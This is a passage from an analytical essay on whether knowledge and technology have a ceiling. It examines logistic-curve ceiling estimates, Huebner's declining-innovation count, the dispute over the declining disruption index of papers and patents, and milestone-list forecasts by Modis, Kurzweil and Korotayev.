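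Some researchers think a forecaster can find the ceiling well before the halfway point. Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska (2014), in *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications*, accept that standard fits may be unreliable early, because very different ceilings can fit almost equally well. They suggest looking instead for the moment when growth is accelerating fastest. On a logistic curve this happens at about 21% of the ceiling, so dividing the level at that moment by 0.211 gives an estimate of $L$.

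Estimating a ceiling from the point where growth accelerates fastest gives mixed results. In Germany, mobile phone subscriptions were accelerating fastest in 1999, when there were 0.28 per inhabitant, which implies a ceiling of 1.33. By 2013 there were 1.30. For Slovakia, however, the method gives ceilings from 0.57 to 1.89, depending on where in the early data the peak in acceleration is placed and how it is calculated.

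They also applied it to loyalty cards issued by a chain of Polish shops, and estimated from ten weeks of data that the total would level off between 478,000 and 515,000. Their weekly figures add up to about 464,000 cards by November 2013, when the chain was issuing only around 1,000 more a week. The estimate seems to have been close, but probably because the method picked out a random fluctuation that happened to give a good answer. The number of cards issued per week mostly fell during those ten weeks, from 6,173 to 3,496, when it should still have been rising on a logistic curve that had reached only 21% of its ceiling.

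### Why early estimates tend to be too low

Modis himself warns that, whatever program a forecaster uses, the fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times, weighting the points differently each time, and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". This is usually the fit that gives most weight to recent data. Even with this correction, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

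The fruit fly example suggests one possible cause. When the third count was a little too low, the formula produced a ceiling far below the true one. When it was a little too high, the formula produced no ceiling, and a forecaster looking for one will probably discard that result or use a program that can't return it. The errors that remain are then the estimates that are too low.

Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level. Because a logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, such estimates place the inflection point in the present. When they refit a logistic curve to one of their simulated epidemics as new cases arrive, the estimated inflection date moves forward with the forecast date until the real inflection point is reached. A forecaster using this method would repeatedly announce that growth was about to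 slow, as many peak oil forecasters did.

They therefore advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true ceiling, except when the damping grows fast as soon as the quantity starts to rise. In that case they would treat the estimate as an upper bound. This exception seems unsafe, because growth in the endless field of ideas slows sharply from the start but has no ceiling, so the logistic estimate of 300 is far too low. Fitting the same straight line between years 10 and 20 raises the estimate to 500, and fitting it between years 20 and 50 raises it to 900.

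A forecaster can test an estimated ceiling by dropping the most recent data, refitting the curve, and seeing whether the estimate changes. If the estimate has risen every time new data arrived, it will probably rise again. A stable estimate is more credible, although the process behind the growth could still change later.

If the advice to read early estimates as lower bounds is even roughly right, it undermines the argument that a slowing trend makes some future level impossible, because that argument depends on an upper bound. Learning that a quantity's ceiling is at least 1,000 gives no reason to think the quantity can't reach a million.

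### When a fitted ceiling deserves trust

An estimate is much more reliable when the ceiling comes from evidence other than the growth curve. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are. In the simplest models of an epidemic, an outbreak reaches herd immunity once a share $1 - 1/R_0$ of the population has caught the disease, where $R_0$ is the number of people each infected person would infect at the start. If $R_0$ is 3, the share is two thirds. Forecasters can then concentrate on when growth will slow. Even this approach can fail early in an epidemic, because estimates of $R_0$ for a new disease are very uncertain.

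Modis asks for similar evidence before fitting an S-curve: a well-defined "species" that can multiply, and competition for a limited resource. But he also accepts a good fit over a large part of the curve as an argument in itself, reasoning that a process that looks like S-curve growth must be S-curve growth. This second test is much weaker than the first, since Meade and Islam could not identify the right model from its fit.

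A known population can also be the wrong limit. Assuming that each German would have at most one mobile phone subscription would have put the ceiling at 1.0 per inhabitant, but the country passed that level because people could have more than one. A finite resource doesn't always provide a reliable limit either. American oil production followed Modis's fitted curve until the curve was about 80% complete, when fracking made it possible to extract oil that conventional wells could not. He now fits the two kinds of oil separately, which keeps the ceiling for conventional wells but gives up the one for American oil as a whole.

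The other condition is that the data extend past the inflection point, preferably well past it. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical up to their common inflection point at 0.5 and then slow at different rates. The damping they specify implies ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. A forecaster who knew that the curve was symmetric could rule out all but the first, but would have to learn this from understanding the process.

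Passing an inflection point doesn't prove that growth has a ceiling. If yearly additions shrink in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, they have already peaked, but their total still grows without limit. Late data can locate a ceiling fairly well if one exists, but whether one exists depends on what is slowing the growth.

Knowledge as a whole meets neither condition. The spread of a single idea is different because the number of people who might learn it is finite and roughly known. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes models that treat ideas much like infections, with the logistic curve as one of the simplest. An idea must stop spreading once everyone has heard of it, but people can still have new ideas. Some narrow fields also have a subject of known size. Explorers knew the size of the Earth, for instance, so they could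 tell how much of its surface remained unmapped. Nobody has a comparable figure for the number of undiscovered ideas in physics or medicine.

There is also no good evidence that knowledge has passed an inflection point. The number of papers in the Web of Science has kept growing each year. The number of American physics doctorates has plateaued, but that measures the supply of new physicists, not what they discover.

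Modis also points out that a forecaster has to choose between fitting a curve to the figures for each period and fitting it to the running total, and that this choice can change the forecast dramatically. Fitting a curve to Microsoft's inflation-adjusted quarterly revenue implied that revenue would level off and stay there, while fitting one to cumulative revenue implied that quarterly revenue would eventually fall to zero. In 2007 he preferred the cumulative fit because he thought the company was filling a niche that might already be half full.

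The same choice arises with measures of knowledge. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) fits a logistic curve to the cumulative number of patents in a technology, and notes that the estimated ceiling may be highly uncertain and unstable when the history is short. The choice of a cumulative count matters at least as much as the short history, because a ceiling on that count would mean that inventors eventually stop patenting in that technology.

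## Counting inventions, patents and citations

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) tried to estimate the limit of technology as a whole by counting inventions. He concluded that innovation had peaked in 1873 and that technology had already reached 85% of its limit. He expected it to reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. In 2023 a much larger study of citations found that new papers and patents were becoming less likely to break with earlier work. At least part of each trend comes from how people kept and counted the records.

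### A limit of 8,500 events

Huebner was looking for an economic limit, like the one that stops anyone from digging a canal across the United States, rather than a physical one. His data came from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 that happened after the Dark Ages, divided the number in each year by the world's population, and called the result the rate of innovation.

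Huebner then compared two models. If technology has no limit, he reasoned, people have more and more technology to build on, so the rate should rise exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should rise until technology is halfway there and then fall back towards zero, tracing a bell curve. To allow for a growing population, he made the bell taller and narrower as the number of people increased:

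$$r = k_1 P^{k_2} \exp\left(-k_3\left[P^{k_2}(t-\mu)\right]^2\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of events per year per billion people, $P$ is world population in billions, $t$ is the year, and the other letters are constants he fitted to the data. The fitted curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events per billion people. In 2024 it falls below three, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

Multiplying the rate by the population gives the number of events per year, and adding these up over all time, past and future, gives Huebner's limit. If the 7,198 events so far are 85% of the total, the total is about 8,500, which leaves only about 1,300 important events still to come.

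### What dividing by population does

Huebner points out that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew even faster. With standard population figures, his formula gives just over 20 events in 1873, about 40 in 1980 and 35 in 2003. The yearly total kept rising for a century after the supposed peak in 1873. Even at the Dark Ages rate of three per billion, a world of eight billion people would produce 24 events a year, slightly more than in 1873.

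He also drew an exponential curve for technology without a limit, on which the number of innovations per year grows by 0.7% a year and so doubles in a century. World population grew 3.77-fold between 1900 and 2000. If technology had followed this curve, innovations per head would have fallen by 47% over the century, compared with 62% on his bell curve. He wanted to use the falling rate per head to tell whether technology has a limit, but the rate falls in both cases.

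Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that innovators are a shrinking percentage of the world's population. If population grows mostly in places where few people have the schooling or money to invent, innovations per head will fall even if inventors are as productive as ever.

Huebner anticipates this objection, replying that dividing by other measures, such as income or education spending, would make the decline steeper. World income per head rose 9.6-fold over the century, and spending on education probably rose at least as fast. This is true, but dividing by income or education measures the return on effort, much as research productivity does, and returns can fall forever without knowledge reaching a ceiling.

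Like a logistic curve, Huebner's formula has a built-in ceiling, because the area under a bell curve is finite. If historians instead kept adding 35 events a year, the number his formula gives for 2003, their list would pass his limit around 2040 and keep growing. The number added each year per person would still fall as long as the population grew. Huebner compared the bell curve only with exponential growth, not with a constant rate like this one.

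He also suggests that his data could reflect a limit of the human brain rather than of technology. If so, he says, artificial intelligence or tools that help people filter information might raise the rate again.

### Events that historians haven't noticed yet

Huebner's method works only if the compilers applied the same standard to every period. That is difficult, because the importance of an event can take decades to become clear. Research on mRNA vaccines, for example, looks much more important since the COVID-19 pandemic than it could have to anyone compiling a list in 2004. Suppose that ten important events happen every year, and that each year historians recognise 5% of those they have missed so far. A list compiled in 2004 would include nine of the ten events from 1954 but only four of the ten from 1994. Innovation would appear to have fallen by more than half, even though its rate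 had not changed.

Compilers can also include too many recent events. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which Huebner regards as marginal improvements. As he says, removing them would make the decline steeper. Recent events that get into the news may be over-represented, while those whose importance isn't obvious yet are missing, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

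John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a Californian think tank, made the related objection in Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) that more and more progress happens inside computers, where people don't see it as innovation. Huebner replied that an innovation too obscure for historians of technology to notice is probably minor. That is reasonable for any single improvement, but it fails when minor improvements add up. Decades of steady gains in the number of transistors on a chip, for example, would fill only a few entries in a list of events.

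A review of the paper, apparently also by Smart, accepts that human innovation may be slowing and suggests that people lose interest in new technology as it satisfies more of their needs. A MetaFilter post with the same title as Huebner's paper, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), quotes this argument. Such a limit would change if people's wants changed.

Modis took a middle position in Arthur Magazine. He agreed that technological change can't accelerate forever, but thought that about as much change lay ahead as behind. That would put technology at 50% of its limit rather than 85%.

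The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. The decline in Huebner's series is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the taste of its compilers, Bunch and Hellemans. The two sources could still share a bias, because every historian has had less time to judge recent work.

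### Patents per head

Huebner checked the list by counting the patents issued each year to American residents and dividing by the American population. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which events are important, or on population growth in poor countries. The rate peaked in 1916, and he thought its history looked more like a bell curve than exponential growth.

The rate does not look much like a bell curve either. By 1985 it had fallen to half its peak, according to Reason (2005), but by 1999 it was back at 75% of the peak. A 50% increase in 14 years is hard to reconcile with the falling side of a bell curve.

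Patent counts also depend on the law, which changed a lot during the period, as the Adam Smith Institute notes. The count can rise without any increase in invention if courts begin to allow patents on software, or fall while companies invent as much as before if they come to prefer secrecy. The patent series therefore can't confirm that invention peaked in 1916, and it gives no independent reason to believe in a limit.

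### The disruption index

In *Papers and Patents are Becoming Less Disruptive Over Time* (*Nature*, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined whether new work displaces earlier work, rather than counting inventions per head. The index they used treats a paper as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing its references, because it has presumably made those references less relevant. If they cite the paper together with its references, the index treats it as consolidating existing knowledge.

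The disruption index, also called the CD index, turns this into a score between −1 and 1:

$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

$N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, $N_B$ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ the number that cite only its references. The 2023 study counted citations from the five years after publication.

Suppose a paper cites two older papers, and eight papers cite it or its references over the next five years. Three cite only the new paper, one cites both it and a reference, and four cite only the references. The score is (3 − 1)/8, or 0.25. The table shows how the score changes if a database loses the two references, or if the paper has a much longer reference list and 36 later papers cite only those references.

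| | Cite only the new paper | Cite it and a reference | Cite only its references | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| References missing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Longer reference list | 3 | 1 | 36 | 0.05 |

In all three cases, the same four papers cite the new one. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it.

Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. According to Curry and Waltman's summary in *Disruption eruption* (2026), the average fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to values close to zero. The patent series starts in 1980, and a reconstruction of the method shows its average falling from 0.39 to 0.05.

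The average can fall without breakthroughs running out. The 2023 study also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year had stayed nearly constant while the total grew. It attributed the decline in the average partly to researchers drawing on a narrower range of existing knowledge, a habit they could change.

### Patents that seemed to cite nothing

The 2023 study used a patent database that begins in 1976 and left out citations to anything older. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026) show how much this matters in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* Their correction first appeared in *Research Policy* in 2024. One patent from 1980 cites 13 patents, all issued between 1958 and 1974, so the study treated it as citing none. But the study counted all 11 citations in a patent from 2003, because the patents it cites were all issued since 1987.

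When Macher and colleagues restored the older citations, the average score for 1980 fell from 0.39 to 0.09. The average for 2010 stayed at 0.05, because few patents from that year cite anything from before 1976. The decline therefore shrinks from 0.34 to 0.04, so the missing citations account for 88% of the original decline.

They also tried different cut-offs. Ignoring citations to patents from before 1986 produces a sharp decline after 1986, and a cut-off of 1996 produces one after 1996. This is very good evidence that the steep fall comes from the cut-off, since real changes in invention would not depend on which starting year a researcher chose. The bias is larger for mechanical patents than for information technology patents, where inventors cite more recent work.

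After the correction, a decline from 0.09 to 0.05 remains. Macher and colleagues call it marginal because it covers only 2% of the range from −1 to 1. But it is also a 44% fall from the starting value, so whether it seems small depends on which comparison one uses.

A 1999 American law caused a different error in the recent data. The patent office began to publish applications 18 months after filing, and inventors began to cite applications as well as granted patents. By 2015, applications made up a quarter of all citations in new patents. Ignoring these citations makes recent patents look more disruptive than they are. After correcting for this too, Macher and colleagues find that average disruptiveness has been fairly stable since 2005.

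They also find that the number of patents with scores above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. The share of patents with such scores may well have fallen, though, because their data contain an average of about 118,000 patents a year for 1980 to 2010 and 277,000 a year for 2011 to 2016.

### Papers that seemed to cite nothing

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a similar problem with papers. Because of a bug in a graphics program, the 2023 study's charts of the distribution of scores omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, but its averages included them. Most of these records listed no references.

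Papers with a score of 1 make up 4.3% of the study's Web of Science papers, so they contribute 0.043 to the average score. The average in the original authors' reply is only 0.040, so these papers account for essentially all of it. Patents with a score of 1 contribute 0.049 to an average of 0.123, or about 40%. This explains why removing the top scores almost eliminates the decline for papers but only reduces it for patents.

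To check whether the works really cited nothing, Holst and colleagues read the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Databases are missing references more often for older publications, so the share of false top scores falls over time, which lowers the average.

They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. The average score fell in the shuffled network almost exactly as it had in the real one. Random citations can't become less innovative, so the fall must come from properties that the shuffling preserved, such as which papers have no references.

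### The original authors' reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, accept that the charts were faulty but reject the conclusion. They defend keeping works without references because some open new fields, and they cite Dennis Gabor's paper on holography as an example.

Park and colleagues also criticise the data. Because Web of Science is not open, Holst and colleagues drew their sample of papers from the free database SciSciNet, where the proportion of works without references is about three times as high as in Web of Science. Park and colleagues matched most of SciSciNet's records to another database and found that 20% were not research, including millions of editorials and book reviews and 456 guides from the *For Dummies* series. Web of Science included 48 of the 100 sampled papers and properly recorded the references of 45. The 2023 study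 had excluded the other three.

This is a strong objection to using the 93% figure for Web of Science, but it doesn't establish that the 972,161 top-scoring papers there are genuine. Checking that would require drawing a random sample of those papers and reading the originals, which is difficult for outsiders because the database's licence kept the original authors from sharing the records.

Their most important evidence is that the decline persists under the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for works with no recorded references. On the original data, the predicted score for papers falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. For patents, it falls by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, but the 1976 cut-off in the original patent data still affects this figure.

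With more than 22 million papers, almost any trend will be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. A fall of 0.082 is twice the average score and isn't trivial. But Park and colleagues also note that an increase of that size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile, which means that most scores lie so close together that a small change in score produces a large change in rank. This makes it hard to interpret their finding that disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points even when papers with no references are excluded.

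The adjustment also deals only with papers whose references are all missing from the database. If a paper cites 20 others and the database contains only five, its score will usually still be too high, as in the patent study. If such gaps are more common in older papers, they could explain part of the remaining decline.

Park and colleagues also object to the shuffling test, because shuffling preserves part of the index. They repeat the test with a version of the index that ignores later papers citing only a work's references, and find that it declines in the real network but not in the shuffled one. But after shuffling, hardly any later paper cites both a work and its references, so nearly every work scores about 1. A work with missing references also scores 1. The shuffled average would therefore stay flat even if missing references had caused the whole decline in the real network.

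### Where the dispute stands

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that longer reference lists could lower the index even if every database were perfect. As researchers publish more papers and cite more of them, a new paper's references attract more citations, which pushes the new paper's score towards zero, as in the last row of the table. The 2023 study included adjustments for changing citation practices, but Petersen and colleagues find that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist.

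*Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues on 12 August 2026, about three years after they submitted it, together with a reply. The published title says dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, which is more cautious than the preprint's title. In a press release from VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, a co-author goes further and says that almost the entire decline disappears. He adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, announced that its team had refuted the criticism.

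Neither announcement settled the dispute. In September 2026, Curry and Waltman, who study how research works, observed that the argument was continuing elsewhere and blamed much of the trouble on closed data and slow publication. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise. There is strong evidence that the steep decline for patents was mostly an artefact. Missing references probably inflated the decline for papers, but nobody has shown convincingly how much of that decline remains after correcting for them.

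It is also unclear how much the index has to do with innovation. Larregue (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, rejects any connection. Even if the index is valid, consolidating work can be extremely valuable. Lorenz-Meyer (2024), in *Study completes new analysis of patents to refute earlier claim*, gives the discovery of mRNA in the 1960s as an example of disruptive research and the mRNA vaccines as an example of consolidation.

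### Errors that change over time

A recording error that stays constant over time doesn't create a trend. If a database lost the references of 5% of papers from every year, the average disruption score would be too high throughout, but the error wouldn't make it fall. A false trend appears when the records for one period are more complete than those for another. Gaps in old citation records make old papers look more disruptive than they were, and gaps in historians' knowledge of recent events make the present look less inventive than it is, so both errors make the past look better by comparison.

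Researchers can look for such errors without knowing the true trend. Macher and colleagues did so by moving the cut-off year. Historians could run a similar test on Huebner's list by compiling it again in 2030 with the same standards. If they added many events from the 1990s and hardly any from the 1890s, part of the decline in the original list would have come from compiling it too early.

In an inventory they helped compile, Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that report declining disruptiveness. The count alone isn't very persuasive, because studies that apply the same index to similar databases may share the same errors. A few are more informative because they instead use the wording of documents, similarities between products, or how often new firms displace old ones. Other studies find that disruptiveness is rising in young fields such as artificial intelligence and fetal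 surgery, which would be surprising if the index always fell for purely mechanical reasons.

Comparing countries in the same period can also avoid some of the errors that come with old records. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. The study found that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age. Disruptive papers make up a smaller share of research in countries with older scientists, such as the United States and Japan, than in China and India. If ageing explains part of the decline, universities could reverse that part by hiring more young scientists.

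## Lists of historic milestones

Huebner counted thousands of events, but other forecasters use only a dozen or two turning points, such as the invention of writing and the Industrial Revolution. The gaps between these milestones have shrunk from hundreds of thousands of years to a few decades. Theodore Modis, who defended S-curve forecasting in the 1994 study with Debecker, infers from such lists that change is about to slow. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used much of the same data to argue that technical change will become too fast to foresee, a point known as the technological singularity.

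### From dates to a curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, started from 13 lists of turning points, including one by the astronomer Carl Sagan and one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He merged their 302 dates into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. He then wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world, which nobody can measure directly. So he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the number of years until the next milestone. If all milestones have the same importance $I$, the complexity added by milestone $i$ is

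$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $\Delta T_i$ is the gap to the next one. Halving the gap doubles the complexity.

The table applies this to the 14 milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026). The units of complexity are arbitrary, so the last column divides 1,000 by the gap.

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Complexity added |
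|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.005 |
| 3 | Burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 0.033 |
| 5 | Cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 4,620 | 0.22 |
| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 0.34 |
| 7 | Classical thought, democracy | 2,536 | 1,121 | 0.89 |
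| 8 | Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 1.1 |
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Industrial Revolution | 200 | 103 | 9.7 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 | 21.7 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 21.7 |
| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 | 35.7 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 | not yet known | not yet known |

Modis assumes that complexity accumulates along a logistic curve, so the amount added per milestone should follow the curve's derivative, which is shaped like a bell:

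$$f'(x) = \frac{M\alpha}{\left(1+e^{-\alpha(x-x_0)}\right)\left(1+e^{\alpha(x-x_0)}\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the number of the milestone, $x_0$ is the position of the peak, $\alpha$ sets how steep the sides are, and $M$ is the total complexity that will ever accumulate. He uses the milestone number instead of the date because a graph against calendar time would be flat for almost all of history and then nearly vertical. The best fit puts the peak at 13.71, between the Internet and AI.

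In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) converts the curve's height at each future milestone into a gap in years. The height at number 14 implies a gap of 27 years, so the next milestone after AI should come in 2050. The following gaps are 35 and 57 years, which put the next two milestones in 2085 and 2142, and the two after those fall in 2251 and 2481. These forecasts span almost five centuries and are based on fourteen dates. His 2002 forecasts reached 10,800 years ahead, and he concluded from the symmetry of the curve that the universe had about 15 billion years left.

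### Where the decline comes from

The last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent value in the table is also the highest. AI has no value yet because nobody knows when the next milestone will come. All 13 values therefore lie before the fitted peak at 13.71, so the predicted decline is entirely extrapolation.

Modis notes that the gaps between milestones have recently been shrinking more slowly. On average, each gap has been 2.2 times shorter than the one before, but the last two factors were only 1 (no change) and 1.6. Complexity is still growing, though more slowly, and a similar pause has happened before. The gap barely shrank between milestones 7 and 8, from 1,121 years to 928, and then dropped to 287.

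The list can't show a decline before 2051. By this measure, AI will have added less complexity than the Internet only if no new milestone arrives before then. If Modis is right about 2050, the first fall will come with the milestone after that, and nobody will be able to confirm it until at least 2077.

His estimate of the peak has also moved. In 2002, the last milestone with a value was number 27, and the fitted peak was at 27.89, which he dated to around 1990. In 2025, the last milestone with a value was number 13 on the new list, and the fitted peak was at 13.71. Both times the peak was less than one milestone beyond the data, and the value measured between the two estimates was the highest so far. The estimated inflection point in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic moved later in the same way.

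### What an R-squared of 0.98 is worth

Modis reports an $R^2$ of 0.98 between his fitted values and the data, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line when the two are plotted against each other. But the first eight values are so small that they hardly affect the result, and Modis says that the six milestones since the Renaissance heavily influence the fit. Those six supply only five values, and the curve has three adjustable parameters.

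An exponential, which never peaks, fits almost as well. Fitting both curves to the table's 13 values by ordinary least squares gives an $R^2$ of about 0.97 for the bell curve and 0.96 for the exponential. The exponential predicts the next milestone in about 2040, with each later gap 36% shorter than the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite total, so this curve implies infinitely many milestones before about 2070.

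Even that date depends on the fitting method. Fitting the exponential to the logarithms of the values, so that early milestones count as much as recent ones, gives an $R^2$ of 0.98 and puts the pile-up in about 2033. The same 13 values are compatible with a peak around now and with singularities at two different dates.

Modis knows that a high $R^2$ can mislead. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) pointed out that a steep line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, although neither fits the other well. He now also reports the slope and intercept of the line relating fitted values to data, which would reveal such a mismatch but not whether a different curve would have fit as well.

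In 2002 Modis compared the two curves and preferred the logistic, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. These percentages are the chances of seeing at least that much misfit if the curve were right, so neither curve failed the test. The logistic has one extra parameter, and it reduced the misfit by more than an extra parameter usually would by chance. That would be fairly strong evidence of a bend if the error estimates were sound. However, the curves differ mainly in the most recent period, and Modis had only one entry for each milestone of the last hundred years. He says that he arbitrarily gave these the average error.

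### A forecast that met its date

Modis's best argument against a singularity is that predictions from an exponential trend failed. He fitted an exponential in 2002 that put the next three milestones after the Internet, which he dates to 1995, at gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years, in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Within 25 years, milestones should have been arriving every five days. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) added that on the exponential pattern 2025 alone would have more milestones than the whole twentieth century.

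*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2020), an update of the 2002 paper, found that none of the first three predicted milestones had appeared. The logistic curve had put the next milestone 38 years after the last, in about 2033. Modis suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Five years later he decided that AI had already qualified as a milestone in 2023, and he moved the next one to 2050–2052.

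If AI in 2023 was the first milestone since the Internet, it came ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and 15 years later than the exponential forecast of 2002. The logistic curve did somewhat better. The exponential's large error is evidence against that particular curve, but a slower exponential, such as the one that reaches its next milestone in 2040, has not failed yet.

The test also depends on who decides what counts as a milestone, and Modis made both that decision and the forecast. He recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. Social media was later added to the list, but as part of the 2023 milestone, together with AI and big data.

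If a different compiler had given social media its own entry, dated 2008, the exponential's first prediction would have come true, and the last two values in the table would be 77 and 67, more than three times the highest earlier value. A stricter compiler might leave out the Internet as only a step on the way to AI. The gap after the transistor would then be 74 years, with a value of 13.5, and the decline would already have begun. Both choices seem defensible, but they lead to different forecasts.

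In 2006 Modis also reached the conclusion of a slowdown by a different method, starting from Kurzweil's "knee", the point at which exponential growth starts to look explosive. He argued from three examples of S-curves that growth can increase less than a hundredfold after the knee. Applying this limit to milestones, he estimated that the pace of change would peak around 2020, at one new milestone every half year. He thought this agreed well with his logistic fit, given how crude both methods were. But the logistic fit gave one milestone in 38 years, so the two estimates of the pace differed by a factor of about 75.

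### The same record read as a singularity

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the first of the two happened, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line. According to Modis, all of the data came from two of his own articles, which used 14 lists. Two of the lists were not independent of the others, and one of these consisted of Modis's own guesses. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, an average of 13 of the others, and claimed support from 15 independent sources. His date for the singularity, 2045, rests largely on trends in computing power rather than on this chart.

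Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a similar list in 2003 and plotted the number of milestones per year instead of the gap between them. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, fitted a hyperbola to both lists:

$$y = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

Here $y$ is the number of milestones per year at time $t$, and $t^*$ is the date at which $y$ becomes infinite. For the list from Modis and Kurzweil, the best fit has $C = 2.054$ and $t^* = 2029$, with an $R^2$ of 0.9989. For Panov's list, $C$ is 1.886, $t^*$ is 2027 and $R^2$ is 0.9991.

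The hyperbola is the exponential in another form. If each gap is a fraction $q$ of the one before, then all the gaps from now on add up to the present gap divided by $1-q$. This sum is the time left until $t^*$, so the rate of milestones is

$$\frac{1}{\text{gap}} = \frac{1/(1-q)}{t^*-t}$$

Because $C$ is close to 2, each gap between milestones is about half the previous one. Taken literally, the fit for the Modis–Kurzweil list implies that milestones would follow the Internet in about 2012 and 2020, with infinitely many by 2029.

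Korotayev doesn't read it literally. He compares it with a formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960. The formula fits the population very well up to the early 1970s, but becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. A rounded version gives more than 100 billion people for 2025. Population growth instead stopped following the hyperbola in the 1970s and slowed. Korotayev expects technological growth to do the same, and thinks its slowdown began some decades before the fitted date.

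Population is a good example of hyperbolic growth that ended, but the fitted curve doesn't predict the end. The case for a slowdown rests on the analogy with population and on other evidence, including Huebner's count of inventions and Modis's milestone papers. Modis's slowdown can't count as separate support, since it comes from one of the lists Korotayev is interpreting.

| Author | Record | Curve | Date | What should happen then |
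|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | 28 milestones since the big bang | Bell | About 1990 | Change starts to slow |
| Modis, 2025 and 2026 | 14 milestones since fire | Bell | Between 1995 and 2023 | Change starts to slow |
| Kurzweil | Modis's lists | Straight line on logarithmic axes | 2045, largely from computing trends | Singularity |
| Korotayev | Modis–Kurzweil list | Hyperbola | 2029 | Turn towards slower change |
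| Korotayev | Panov's list | Hyperbola | 2027 | Turn towards slower change |

Other methods give different dates. In the Technology Networks interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, Korotayev places one singularity in 2018 and another in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. He again interprets them as points where growth slows.

### Would any list do?

Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones. He changed his mind because the two had worked independently, from different sources, and produced lists that followed almost the same curve. But the lists differ a lot. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, one has ten entries and the other seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between them really weak.

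The agreement is much less impressive if nearly any list would give the same curve. In the table of 14 milestones, the gap after each of the first twelve is between 44% and 90% of the milestone's age in 2000. That roughly twofold variation is barely visible on a graph that runs from decades to billions of years. Suppose an invented list starts four billion years ago, and each event is a random 20% to 60% as old as the one before. The gap after each event is then 40% to 80% of that event's age, and a plot of the rate against age on logarithmic axes has an $R^2$ of about 0.999.

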